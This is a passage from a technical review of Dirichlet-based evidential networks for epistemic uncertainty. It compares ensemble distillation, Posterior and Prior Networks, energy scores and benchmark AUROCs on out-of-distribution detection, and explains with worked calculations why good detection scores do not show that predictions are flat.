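A Dirichlet whose mean is far from uniform cannot be flat, though a uniform mean does not prove flatness. The Posterior Network's distance of 0.47 on house numbers is the same as that of a network that gives 75% to one class on every image and divides the rest evenly. Its predictions there are therefore far from flat, although its architecture guarantees flat predictions on inputs far enough from the training data. Networks trained with the original evidential loss came closest to uniform, but they were also unsure about familiar images and classified only 75% of them correctly.

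The separately trained density does much better, but it still gives CIFAR-100 images a distance of 0.33, equivalent to assigning one class a probability of 64%. A ten-class network whose parameters are all at least 1 needs evidence of about 15 or more to produce that prediction. The density's advantage may come partly from better features, since its classifier was 95.0% accurate, compared with 81.7% for the Posterior Network and 88.8% for Yoon and Kim's method.

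The flatness of the predictions depends on the scale of the evidence. In an ablation without the factor n, the distance from uniform on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.33 to 0.0004, but predictions on familiar images also became almost uniform. The AUROC was still 90.0%. Multiplying all the evidence by a constant does not change how precision ranks the inputs, so the AUROC cannot show whether the scale is right. If the density does not separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones clearly enough, no scale makes the predictions sharp on familiar images and flat on unfamiliar ones.

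The method also performed poorly on spectra from the LAMOST telescope. Carlotti and colleagues trained it to distinguish galaxies from quasars and used stars as the OOD inputs. The method's AUROC was 67.9%, compared with 53.2% for the Posterior Network and 74.3% for an ensemble. They attribute the low scores to features that stars share with galaxies and quasars, and to a training set too small for a good density estimate.

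## The view that uncertainty must come from disagreement between trained models

Shen and colleagues prefer to derive epistemic uncertainty from how much separately trained classifiers disagree about an input, rather than from a density model's estimate of how much training data lies near it. They argue that a single set of weights contains no information about what other data or other training runs would have produced. If they are right, the spread output by a network trained only on labels does not estimate anything.

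### What a single set of weights leaves out

In Bayesian statistics, the training data D leave many settings of the weights w plausible, and P(w | D) is the distribution over them. The second-order prediction for an input x averages over this distribution:

Q(p | x, D) = ∫ Q(p | x, w) × P(w | D) dw.

Here Q(p | x, w) is the second-order prediction of one network with weights w. According to Shen and colleagues, evidential methods replace P(w | D) with a point mass at the trained weights w*, which reduces the integral to Q(p | x, w*). Prediction then needs only one pass through one network. But all of the spread must come from the Dirichlet that this network outputs, and under the usual penalised loss the regularisation weight λ determines the Dirichlet's precision.

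In an ensemble of ordinary classifiers, by contrast, each classifier outputs a single vector of class probabilities, so all the spread comes from differences between classifiers. If retraining on another sample of photographs would change the probability of "cat" from 60% to 90%, the prediction depends heavily on which photographs were in the sample, and a single training run cannot reveal this.

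Shen and colleagues consider randomness in the model practically unavoidable for a meaningful second-order prediction. This claim is a little too strong. Carlotti and colleagues train only one classifier and one density model, yet their Dirichlet narrows with more data. The argument does apply to networks that learn their precision from labels alone.

### Fitting a Dirichlet to several predictions

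Running many networks for every prediction is slow, so researchers train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the others, its teachers. This is called distillation. In its ordinary form, the student learns only the teachers' average prediction and loses their disagreement. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, use a Dirichlet network as the student and train it on the individual predictions. If M teachers predict p⁽¹⁾, …, p⁽ᴹ⁾ for each of N training inputs, the loss is

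L = −(1/NM) × Σᵢ Σₘ ln Dir(p⁽ᵐ⁾(xᵢ) | α(xᵢ)).

Minimising this loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the Dirichlet under which the teachers' predictions are most probable. Bengs and colleagues had objected that labels are not samples from a distribution over class probabilities, but the teachers' predictions are. As long as those predictions differ, the loss is therefore minimised at a finite precision that depends on how widely they are spread.

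Matching moments is easier to do by hand. Suppose the teachers' probabilities for one class have mean m and variance v. A Dirichlet with that mean has a variance of m(1 − m)/(α₀ + 1), so the matching precision is

α₀ = m(1 − m)/v − 1.

Suppose there are two classes, and five teachers give the first class probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The mean is 0.5. The squared deviations add up to 0.001, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of predictions) gives a variance of 0.00025. The precision is 0.25/0.00025 − 1 = 999. If the predictions are instead 0.15, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.85, the mean is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.081 and the precision is about 2.08.

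| Teachers' probabilities for the first class | Matching moments | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | Dir(499.5, 499.5) | Dir(625, 625) |
| 0.15, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 | Dir(1.04, 1.04) | Dir(1.7, 1.7) |
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.50, 0.98, 0.99 | Dir(0.03, 0.03) | Dir(0.3, 0.3) |

The first row is the sharp shape that a Dirichlet network should output for overlapping classes, and the second is the flat shape it should output for an OOD input. Ordinary distillation would predict 50% for both. In the last row, most of the teachers are confident but contradict each other, and the fitted density is concentrated at the two ends. So strong disagreement does not necessarily produce a flat Dirichlet, although mutual information would be high. The differences between the two columns show that five predictions are too few to estimate a spread well.

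### Where the different predictions come from

Malinin and colleagues trained 100 teacher networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Fitting the student to them was difficult because the teachers' predictions on training images sit near the corners of the simplex, where an untrained student's Dirichlet has little density. They divided the logits of both by a temperature above 1, which moves the predictions towards the centre, and gradually lowered the temperature to 1 during training. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) instead summarises the teachers' predictions as a single Dirichlet and uses that as the student's target.

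Fathullah and Gales (2022), in *Self-Distribution Distillation*, avoid separate teachers. During training, they multiply the features entering the last layer by random numbers with a mean of 1, a form of dropout. Repeating this gives several predictions for the same image, which they train with cross-entropy. They also fit a Dirichlet to these predictions and train the noise-free version of the same network to output it. This needs only one training run, but the researcher chooses the amount of noise, which does not depend on the number of training examples.

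Shen and colleagues propose bootstrap distillation, in which each of 100 teacher models trains on a different random 80% of the training data. The aim is to use only the existing data to approximate the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, which requires fresh datasets.

The coin example shows how good this approximation is in a simple case. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the share of heads in a random 8 of those tosses has a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for fresh sets of 10 tosses. With 10,000 tosses, the two values are 0.0023 and 0.0046. The spread shrinks at the right rate but is only about half as large as it should be, because the subsets overlap heavily. The standard bootstrap, which draws as many examples as the original dataset with replacement, does not have this bias here. In neural networks, other randomness in training can add to the spread.

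### More data, more models and the cost

When Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment with growing training sets on bootstrap-distilled networks, mutual information on the test images fell steadily towards zero instead of staying nearly constant as before. This is good evidence that the teachers supply information about uncertainty that the labels could not. However, the test images were familiar, so the experiment does not show how mutual information behaves on unfamiliar ones.

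They also varied the number of teachers from 5 to 100. Detection of OOD images improved with more teachers, especially for networks trained on CIFAR-100, the harder of their two datasets. With 100 teachers, the method was among the best in their benchmark.

That makes 101 training runs for one Dirichlet network, counting the student. Distillation saves time later, when the network makes predictions. Fathullah and Gales measured 11.5 milliseconds per image for an ensemble of five networks and 2.3 for a single distilled one. For large models, even a few extra training runs may take too much compute. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* therefore uses language-model teachers that need less compute, such as a Laplace approximation, which places a normal distribution over the weights around one trained model. On three of four text-classification datasets,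 the Dirichlet student nearly matched this teacher in accuracy and in the quality of its class probabilities.

### Fitting the Dirichlet without a student

In *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (April 2026), Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki proposed skipping the student and fitting a Dirichlet to the ensemble's predictions for each new input. They were motivated by how much single networks vary. On a medical dataset, they trained 50 classifiers that differed only in their random initialisation and let each abstain on its least certain images until its error rate on the rest fell to about 10%. The share of images left ranged from 56% to 69% across the classifiers.

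Their method matches moments as in the example above. With more than two classes, each class gives its own estimate of the precision, and they average these estimates. They tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two medical datasets, with up to 50 networks trained with cross-entropy for 20 passes through the data. Refining the result by maximum likelihood improved accuracy slightly with very small ensembles, but it often made the class probabilities worse.

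The table gives their results on 1,002 DermaMNIST test images of skin lesions. Each method abstained when the variance of its Dirichlet exceeded a threshold, which was chosen on separate images to give an error rate of about 10%.

| Method | Accuracy, all images | Images kept | Accuracy, images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 networks, matching moments | 79.7% | 701 | 89.9% |
| Evidential network, squared error | 75.2% | 559 | 91.4% |
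| Evidential network, averaged cross-entropy | 76.1% | 634 | 91.3% |

The ensemble made predictions for more images, at a slightly higher error rate. Because averaging 50 networks improves accuracy by itself, comparing 50 networks with one does not isolate the benefit of the Dirichlet. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki did not test OOD inputs.

### Whether the models disagree on unfamiliar inputs

These methods give flat predictions on unfamiliar inputs only if the teachers disagree there. Shen and colleagues explicitly assume that, with enough data, the plausible models agree on familiar inputs but still disagree on unfamiliar ones. The teachers' training loss does not reward this disagreement.

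Suppose a linear model has two input features, and the second is zero in every training example. The gradient for the second feature's weight is then always zero, so gradient descent leaves that weight at its random starting value. Models with different starting weights can agree on every familiar input and still disagree when the second feature is not zero, as the assumption requires. But the size of the disagreement depends on the starting weights, not on the data. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the outputs for an input whose second feature is 5 have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the starting weights are ten times larger, the outputs have a standard deviation of 5. With weight decay, the weight shrinks to zero in every model and the disagreement disappears.

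Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives a general formula of this kind for models that fit their training data exactly, and it matched experiments with a median error of 1.9%. Young also proves that models can agree perfectly while a great deal remains unknown. For example, a hidden coin flip might fix the label at one location, while all the training data come from another, where the labels reveal nothing about the coin. The best prediction at the first location is 50%. Models that all predict this have a mutual information of zero, although one look at the coin would settle the label. Retraining on random subsets of the data would not help, because no subset contains any information about the coin.

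The idealised models in these proofs may behave differently from image classifiers, so the measurements matter more. The table gives AUROCs from Malinin and colleagues, who used 100 networks, and from Fathullah and Gales, who used five networks or five dropout passes through one network. The last column uses mutual information, which measures only the disagreement.

| Training data and OOD images | Ensemble | One network, entropy | Ensemble, entropy of the mean | Ensemble, disagreement |
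|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 100 networks | 75.6% | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 100 networks | 70.5% | 76.6% | 81.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, LSUN | 100 networks | 67.5% | 69.7% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 5 networks | 79.8% | 82.9% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 5 networks | 81.8% | 87.2% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 5 dropout passes | 81.8% | 81.6% | 68.3% |

In the first two rows, the networks clearly disagree more on unfamiliar images, and their disagreement provides useful information that the average prediction does not. In the other rows, disagreement either adds nothing to the entropy of the average prediction or does worse than it. The number of networks may explain part of the difference, but the two papers also used different architectures. Dropout, the source of disagreement that takes the least compute, gave the weakest signal.

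Work on larger datasets gives this view less support. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested convolutional networks at ImageNet scale and concluded that disagreement is not a reliable sign of unfamiliar input. It attributed the good detection results of ensembles to averaging, since each network misses different OOD images. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that ensemble diversity, by any measure they tried, contributed little to uncertainty estimates on OOD data, and that a single larger network could provide the same benefits. The strong ImageNet results for ensembles in the 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues therefore do not by themselves show that disagreement is useful.

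*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) counts how many different classes the members of an ensemble predict for the same image. For ordinary ensembles, the count stayed close to 1 even on OOD datasets. Training the members to disagree may make them disagree on familiar inputs too. The ensemble that best detected corrupted ImageNet images had a count of 5.00 on ordinary validation images.

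Disagreement also depends on the size of the networks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged their predictions in groups. The averages of larger groups disagreed less about images of house numbers, as expected, since averages of more networks vary less. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may average over many internal parts in a similar way. In small networks trained on MNIST, disagreement fell as width increased, on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. The AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing rose slightly, so disagreement still ranked unfamiliar images as more uncertain, even though it was smaller overall. A Dirichlet fitted to the wider networks would therefore be further from flat.

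### What the student learns about unfamiliar inputs

Even if the teachers disagree where they should, the student is normally trained only on their predictions for the training inputs, so its loss does not determine its output on other inputs.

Malinin and colleagues observed the consequence in an artificial problem with three classes arranged as spiral arms. They trained an ensemble of 100 networks on 3,000 points and distilled it into one Dirichlet network. Near the data, the Dirichlet network separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty well. Further away, it showed low epistemic uncertainty in some regions where the ensemble did not. They fixed this by also training it on the ensemble's predictions for extra inputs sampled from a thick ring around the data.

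Training inputs are also a poor guide to disagreement because networks tend to agree more on images they have trained on than on new ones. Fathullah and Gales could not use the original distillation method with their CIFAR-100 networks because the networks were too confident on the training images. Bootstrap distillation should have less of this problem, since for each training image there are about 20 teachers out of 100 that have not trained on it.

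Extra inputs also helped on photographs. For CIFAR-100 against LSUN, the AUROC of mutual information was 88.4% for the ensemble and 83.8% for the student. The student's score rose to 86.5% when Malinin and colleagues added CIFAR-10 images to its training data. The student doesn't need these images to be labelled as OOD, as a Prior Network does, because the ensemble supplies the target. With the same extra images, a Prior Network scored 72.7% for CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet, and the student scored 80.5%. The Prior Network did better for CIFAR-10 against LSUN, with CIFAR-100 as the extra images, scoring 95.8% to the student's 93.8%.

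The CIFAR-10 student was also consistently more uncertain than its teacher ensemble on unfamiliar photographs. Malinin and colleagues suspect that the teachers' predictions form shapes that a Dirichlet cannot reproduce, such as a crescent or several separate clusters. Maximum likelihood heavily penalises a density that leaves out any teacher's prediction, so the fitted Dirichlet spreads to cover them all. The extra spread moves the output closer to flat and does not seem to harm detection, but it comes from the choice of distribution rather than from disagreement between the teachers.

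## Whether good detection scores show that the gap has closed

Most of the support for these methods comes from detection scores such as the AUROC. To score well, a network only has to assign less evidence to OOD inputs than to familiar ones. Dirichlet networks are meant to meet a stricter requirement by giving flat predictions on OOD inputs. A network can therefore detect every OOD input without giving a flat prediction for any of them.

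### What the AUROC does not measure

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be perfect even when predictions on OOD inputs are far from flat. Suppose a ten-class network has a precision of 10,000 on every familiar input and 500 on every OOD input. Its vacuity is 0.001 on familiar inputs and 0.02 on OOD inputs, so the AUROC is 100%. But a precision of 500 corresponds to evidence from 490 labels, even though the input is unlike anything in the training data. If the network divides that evidence evenly between the classes, the mutual information is about 0.009 nats, compared with 0.374 for the flat Dirichlet.

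The table compares three possible outputs for an OOD input. With vacuity as the score and a precision of 10,000 on familiar inputs, each output gives an AUROC of 100%. The last column shows how the probability of the second class changes after a Bayesian update on one label of that class, which adds 1 to its concentration parameter.

| Output on the OOD input | Vacuity | Mutual information | Probability of the first class | Second class, before and after one label |
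|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(1, …, 1) | 1 | 0.374 | 10% | 10%, then 18.2% |
| Dir(50, …, 50) | 0.02 | 0.009 | 10% | 10%, then 10.2% |
| Dir(491, 1, …, 1) | 0.02 | 0.008 | 98.2% | 0.2%, then 0.4% |

The difference matters when the evidence is interpreted as a count of labels. If the precision on OOD inputs were 500, each prediction would already contain 490 imaginary labels, and a real one would hardly change it. A rule that flags every input with a vacuity above 0.5 would also miss all the OOD inputs.

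The AUROC can also be very low when the OOD predictions are almost flat. If the precision is 10.1 on familiar inputs and 10.2 on OOD inputs, every prediction is close to flat and the AUROC is 0%.

### Nine methods under the same conditions

Shen and colleagues compared nine kinds of Dirichlet network. They trained them on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, kept 20% of the training images for validation, and used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 as the base networks. The OOD images were SVHN house numbers, pictures of clothing, Tiny ImageNet photographs, and copies of the familiar test images with blur, shuffled pixels or altered contrast. Each OOD set had 10,000 images, as many as the familiar test set. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

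| Method | House numbers, mutual information | House numbers, differential entropy | Clothing, mutual information | Tiny ImageNet, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 97.5% | 97.0% | 93.6% | 87.4% |
| Bootstrap distillation | 97.2% | 97.8% | 94.4% | 89.6% |
| Evidential network, squared error | 96.2% | 96.5% | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| Ensemble distillation | 95.8% | 96.9% | 92.7% | 89.0% |
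| Posterior Network | 94.4% | 95.5% | 89.8% | 86.3% |
| Fisher weighting | 91.3% | 93.7% | 86.9% | 86.1% |
| Self-distribution distillation | 89.1% | 93.3% | 87.9% | 83.9% |
| Prior Network, reverse KL | 72.6% | 77.6% | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| Natural Posterior Network | 17.8% | 67.0% | 21.0% | 26.3% |

Belief matching had the best detection score on house numbers when mutual information was the measure. But its loss does not determine the output on unfamiliar inputs, and its optimal precision on familiar inputs is a number chosen in advance. A high detection score therefore does not require a loss that rewards flat predictions. The comparison also has no ordinary classifier as a baseline, so we cannot tell from it how much the Dirichlet contributes to these scores.

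The results were much weaker on CIFAR-100. Against house numbers, with mutual information as the score, ensemble distillation had an AUROC of 78.1%, the Posterior Network 75.9%, the Prior Network 74.8%, belief matching 71.5% and the evidential network 68.7%. Against the altered CIFAR-100 images, the evidential network scored 50.5%, which is about chance. The Prior Network had trained on Tiny ImageNet photographs as its OOD examples, but it scored only 61.6% against others from the same dataset. Batch normalisation may explain some of this low score. Shen and colleagues found that distilling an ensemble or bootstrap models had its clearest advantage on this harder dataset.

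The Natural Posterior Network's scores can depend heavily on the choice of measure. Mutual information's AUROC of 17.8% means that it was usually lower on house numbers than on familiar images, yet differential entropy ranked them correctly more often than not. This could happen if the density model gave the house numbers more evidence but the network divided it among many classes. For example, a familiar image might produce Dir(101, 1, …, 1) and a house number Dir(20, …, 20). Mutual information would then be 0.035 for the familiar image and 0.022 for the house number, wrongly ranking the house number as more familiar. Differential entropy would be −33.3 and −22.7 respectively, which is the correct order, because it is also lower when the mean favours one class.

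The failure is probably not due to a mistake in one implementation, since Hofman and colleagues also found AUROCs well below chance for this method in their 2026 benchmark on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 25.6% for OOD images similar to the training data and 22.0% for less similar ones. Reversing the score would turn 22.0% into 78.0%, but nobody would know to reverse it without OOD examples to test on.

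### Precision as an energy score

Shen and colleagues explain the good detection scores by comparing Dirichlet networks with a detector that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020. It takes the logits z₁, …, z_K of an ordinary classifier and computes a number called the energy:

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ).

If a Dirichlet network has exponential outputs, the sum inside the energy score's logarithm is the Dirichlet's precision, α₀, so the energy is −ln α₀. Energy and vacuity therefore rank inputs in the same order.

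Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers to have low energy on familiar inputs and high energy on OOD examples. Their loss is

cross-entropy + τ × {E_in[max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + E_out[max(0, m_out − E(x))²]}.

E_in and E_out are averages over the familiar and OOD examples, and τ is a weight. The term for familiar inputs penalises energy above m_in, and the term for OOD inputs penalises energy below m_out. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, the targets of a Prior Network correspond roughly to m_in = −ln 10,000 = −9.2 and m_out = −ln 10 = −2.3. Shen and colleagues conclude that the Dirichlet in such a detector is a computational convenience and not a meaningful statement about uncertainty.

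The comparison fits Prior Networks best. An evidential loss without OOD examples sets a target for the energy on familiar inputs but has no term that raises it elsewhere. It can produce a good detector only if the low energy does not extend to OOD inputs.

A detector's scores need no particular zero point. For example, adding the same number to every logit shifts all the energies equally. This leaves the AUROC unchanged but changes how flat the predictions are.

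An ordinary classifier is a useful check, since cross-entropy training does not determine its precision. Ray compared the energy of such a classifier with the vacuity of an evidential network for detecting OOD images, with both models trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD images | Ordinary classifier, energy | Ordinary classifier, highest class probability | Evidential network, vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 83.8% | 85.9% | 84.3% |
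| CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to CIFAR-10 | 85.5% | 82.7% | 79.5% |
| Random noise | 94.8% | 91.4% | 93.7% |

The evidential network detected house numbers slightly better than the energy score did, but it did worse on the other two sets. The test was small, with one training run per network, and the evidential network was also the less accurate classifier, at 82.0% against 87.1%. Still, the arbitrary precision of an ordinary classifier ranked these images about as well as the precision learned through evidential training. If an arbitrary precision can detect OOD inputs, successful detection is weak evidence that a trained precision measures knowledge.

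### Better detection with more evidence

For losses such as belief matching, the regularisation weight λ sets the precision on familiar inputs. Shen and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 and found that smaller values gave better detection, measured by average AUROC over their four OOD sets.

They attribute the gain to the larger target precision for familiar images, which is 10,010 at the smallest λ. By the Bayesian count, that precision implies 10,000 relevant labels for each image. The network had about 4,000 training images per class, so the best detector's target implied more labels for one image than its whole class contained.

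The same change can move OOD predictions away from flat. Suppose an OOD image receives 5% as much evidence as a familiar one. With ten classes, the results for the four values of λ would be as follows.

| λ | Precision, familiar image | Vacuity, familiar image | Precision, OOD image | Vacuity, OOD image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.50 | 10.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.09 | 15 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 1,010 | 0.01 | 60 | 0.17 |
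| 0.0001 | 10,010 | 0.001 | 510 | 0.02 |

Vacuity ranks the two images correctly in every row, but only the largest λ makes the OOD prediction nearly flat. Vacuity reaches 0.9 only if the total evidence is at most about 1.1. To get there, the network has to reduce the evidence on an OOD image to 1/9 of the familiar level with λ = 0.1, and to 1/9,000 with λ = 0.0001.

The 5% figure is an assumption, and real networks may reduce OOD evidence by a larger factor when λ is small. But Chen and colleagues measured a similar trade-off when they removed the penalty from the original evidential loss.

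### Replacing the evidential loss

If detection depends mainly on a large target for familiar images, the exact loss should matter little. Shen and colleagues tested this by replacing the original losses of belief matching, a Prior Network, a Posterior Network and a Natural Posterior Network with the squared error between logarithms that they had used on the artificial points. On the image datasets, the networks were about as good as with the original losses, both at detecting unfamiliar images and at detecting ambiguous images from their aleatoric uncertainty.

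However, the squared-error replacement has a different optimum. Because it averages logarithms, its best parameter for class k is (1 + 1/λ) raised to the power ηₖ, where ηₖ is the true probability of that class. Suppose there are ten classes, λ = 0.0001, and a familiar image is equally likely to belong to either of two classes. The optimum under belief matching gives each of those two classes a parameter of 5,001, for a precision of 10,010, while the optimum under the squared error gives each of them about 100, for a precision of about 208.

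So the evidence for the same image differs by a factor of about 50 between the two losses, yet their detection scores were similar. One reason may be that this difference rarely appears on the test images. Hofman and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 images have little aleatoric uncertainty, and the two losses have the same optimum for an image with only one plausible class.

### Evidence that follows mistakes

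A network may also give OOD inputs less evidence because they are hard to classify, not because they are unfamiliar. Davies, Roig Vilamala and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* by comparing familiar classes. They trained 90 evidential networks on MNIST digits and compared the uncertainty for each digit with its recall, the share of that digit's test images classified correctly.

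The correlation was −0.9975, so digits that the network often got wrong had higher uncertainty. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was weaker, at −0.85. The ordinary correlation was −0.40 for Prior Networks and −0.49 for an evidential method that generates its own OOD examples.

Davies and colleagues then tried to predict the class from the network's uncertainty alone. They gave simple classifiers one number per test example and no information about which class the evidence favoured. The table compares the best of these classifiers with the full evidential network. The text networks were fine-tuned versions of BERT, a pretrained language model.

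| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy from the uncertainty alone | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 94.3% | 94.0% |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| Blog posts, gender of the writer | 2 | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| Newsgroup posts, topic | 20 | 76.2% | 80.1% |
| MNIST digits | 10 | 37.9% | 98.1% |

On the film reviews, the uncertainty was close to a single value for each class. With a Prior Network, the accuracy from uncertainty alone was 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

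Davies and colleagues blame the penalty of the original evidential loss, which removes evidence when the network makes mistakes. A short calculation supports this. They trained mainly with the cross-entropy of the mean plus that penalty. Suppose that a two-class network gives all its evidence to the class it predicts, and that a share r of those predictions is wrong. With a penalty weight of 1, the average loss is lowest when the parameter a of the predicted class satisfies

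2r × a² − (1 − r) × a − r = 0.

If 5% of the positive predictions are wrong, a is 9.55 and the vacuity is 0.19. If 7% of the negative predictions are wrong, a is 6.72 and the vacuity is 0.26. The vacuity then reveals the predicted class, even if the training data contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

Uncertainty that reflects only how hard an input is to classify can still detect OOD inputs, since many of them are hard to classify. But it will miss an OOD input that has the features of an easy class, and it will flag familiar examples of a difficult class too often. A high AUROC is therefore not enough to tell whether a network's uncertainty reflects unfamiliarity or only difficulty.

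The weaker correlations for methods with OOD examples are encouraging and show that evidence depended less on the class. But Davies and colleagues measured evidence only on familiar test data, so their results do not show how flat the predictions would be on unfamiliar data.

### Larger images and the choice of new labels

Hofman and colleagues' benchmark of 23 methods includes an ordinary classifier, so it is a better guide to whether Dirichlet training helps. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50. Their "near" OOD images showed objects that resemble ImageNet classes but belong to none of them, and their "far" ones were textures and photographs of plants and animals. They scored the evidential and Posterior Networks by vacuity. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three runs.

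| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 77.7% | 77.9% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Evidential network | 73.5% | 74.3% | 86.1% | 89.0% |
| Posterior Network | 54.7% | 56.4% | 83.7% | 88.7% |
| Ensemble of ordinary classifiers | 78.3% | 82.0% | 90.1% | 92.8% |

The evidential network was slightly worse than the ordinary classifier at detecting OOD images on CIFAR-10 and clearly worse on ImageNet, where the Posterior Network was close to chance. Dirichlet training therefore did not improve the ranking in these tests. The results do not show how flat the OOD predictions were, because a low AUROC could come from high precision on OOD images or low precision on familiar ones.

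The benchmark also tested active learning, in which a network repeatedly selects unlabelled examples for people to label. Epistemic uncertainty should help here, because the network should learn most from the examples it is most uncertain about. On CIFAR-10, each network started with 1,000 labelled images and received 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. Averaged over the rounds, test accuracy was 62.2% for the evidential network when it selected images by vacuity, 79.5% for the Posterior Network and 84.3% for the ensemble. An ordinary classifier that received random images reached 79.4%.

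The evidential network did poorly, but this doesn't show that it chose images badly. Evidential networks can be hard to train, and this one may have learned less than an ordinary classifier would have from the same images. Similarly, Hofman and colleagues attribute most of the ensemble's lead to better predictions rather than to better choices of images, because it also did well with randomly chosen images.

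### When a ranking is enough

Many applications do not need a flat prediction. A hospital might send the 5% of scans with the highest uncertainty to a specialist, whatever the values are. It can set the cut-off using familiar scans alone, at the vacuity that only 5% of them exceed. In the example with precisions of 10,000 and 500, any cut-off between 0.001 and 0.02 separates the inputs perfectly.

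Some uses do not need the precision. Shen and colleagues also tested how well their nine methods could identify misclassified CIFAR-10 test images. With the entropy of the mean as the score, every method had an AUROC between 86.0% and 90.4%. This entropy depends only on the class probabilities, so these AUROCs do not measure whether the evidence was realistic.

In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) make a broader case for treating evidential output as a heuristic. Their model estimates how likely people are to click on a search result by multiplying the probability that they look at its position by the probability that they find it relevant. The model outputs a two-class Dirichlet for each of these two probabilities.

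They prove that point masses maximise their training objective, so in theory it does not produce the right amount of spread. They still adopt Meinert and colleagues' argument that evidential learning can provide a reasonable proxy for uncertainty in practice. Rewarding spread-out distributions and stopping training early can together prevent the collapse to a point mass.

Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis tested the model on simulated clicks, for which they knew the true probabilities. With their improved training method, the distributions for the five positions were close to the true values. The model also predicted unseen clicks better than a version that output single probabilities. The theory alone would not have predicted this useful result, but the unseen clicks came from the same simulation as the training clicks, so they do not test whether the distributions become flat for unfamiliar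 searches. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis note that there is no standard way to evaluate epistemic uncertainty, and they judged the position distributions by plotting them.

A ranking that works on ordinary OOD inputs can still fail when someone deliberately alters the inputs. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) attacked Dirichlet networks with small changes to their inputs. Under attack, the uncertainty estimates no longer reliably separated familiar inputs from OOD ones, or correct predictions from mistakes. Similarly, vacuity stayed low under adversarial changes in the evidential networks that Pandey, Choi and Yu trained without a penalty.
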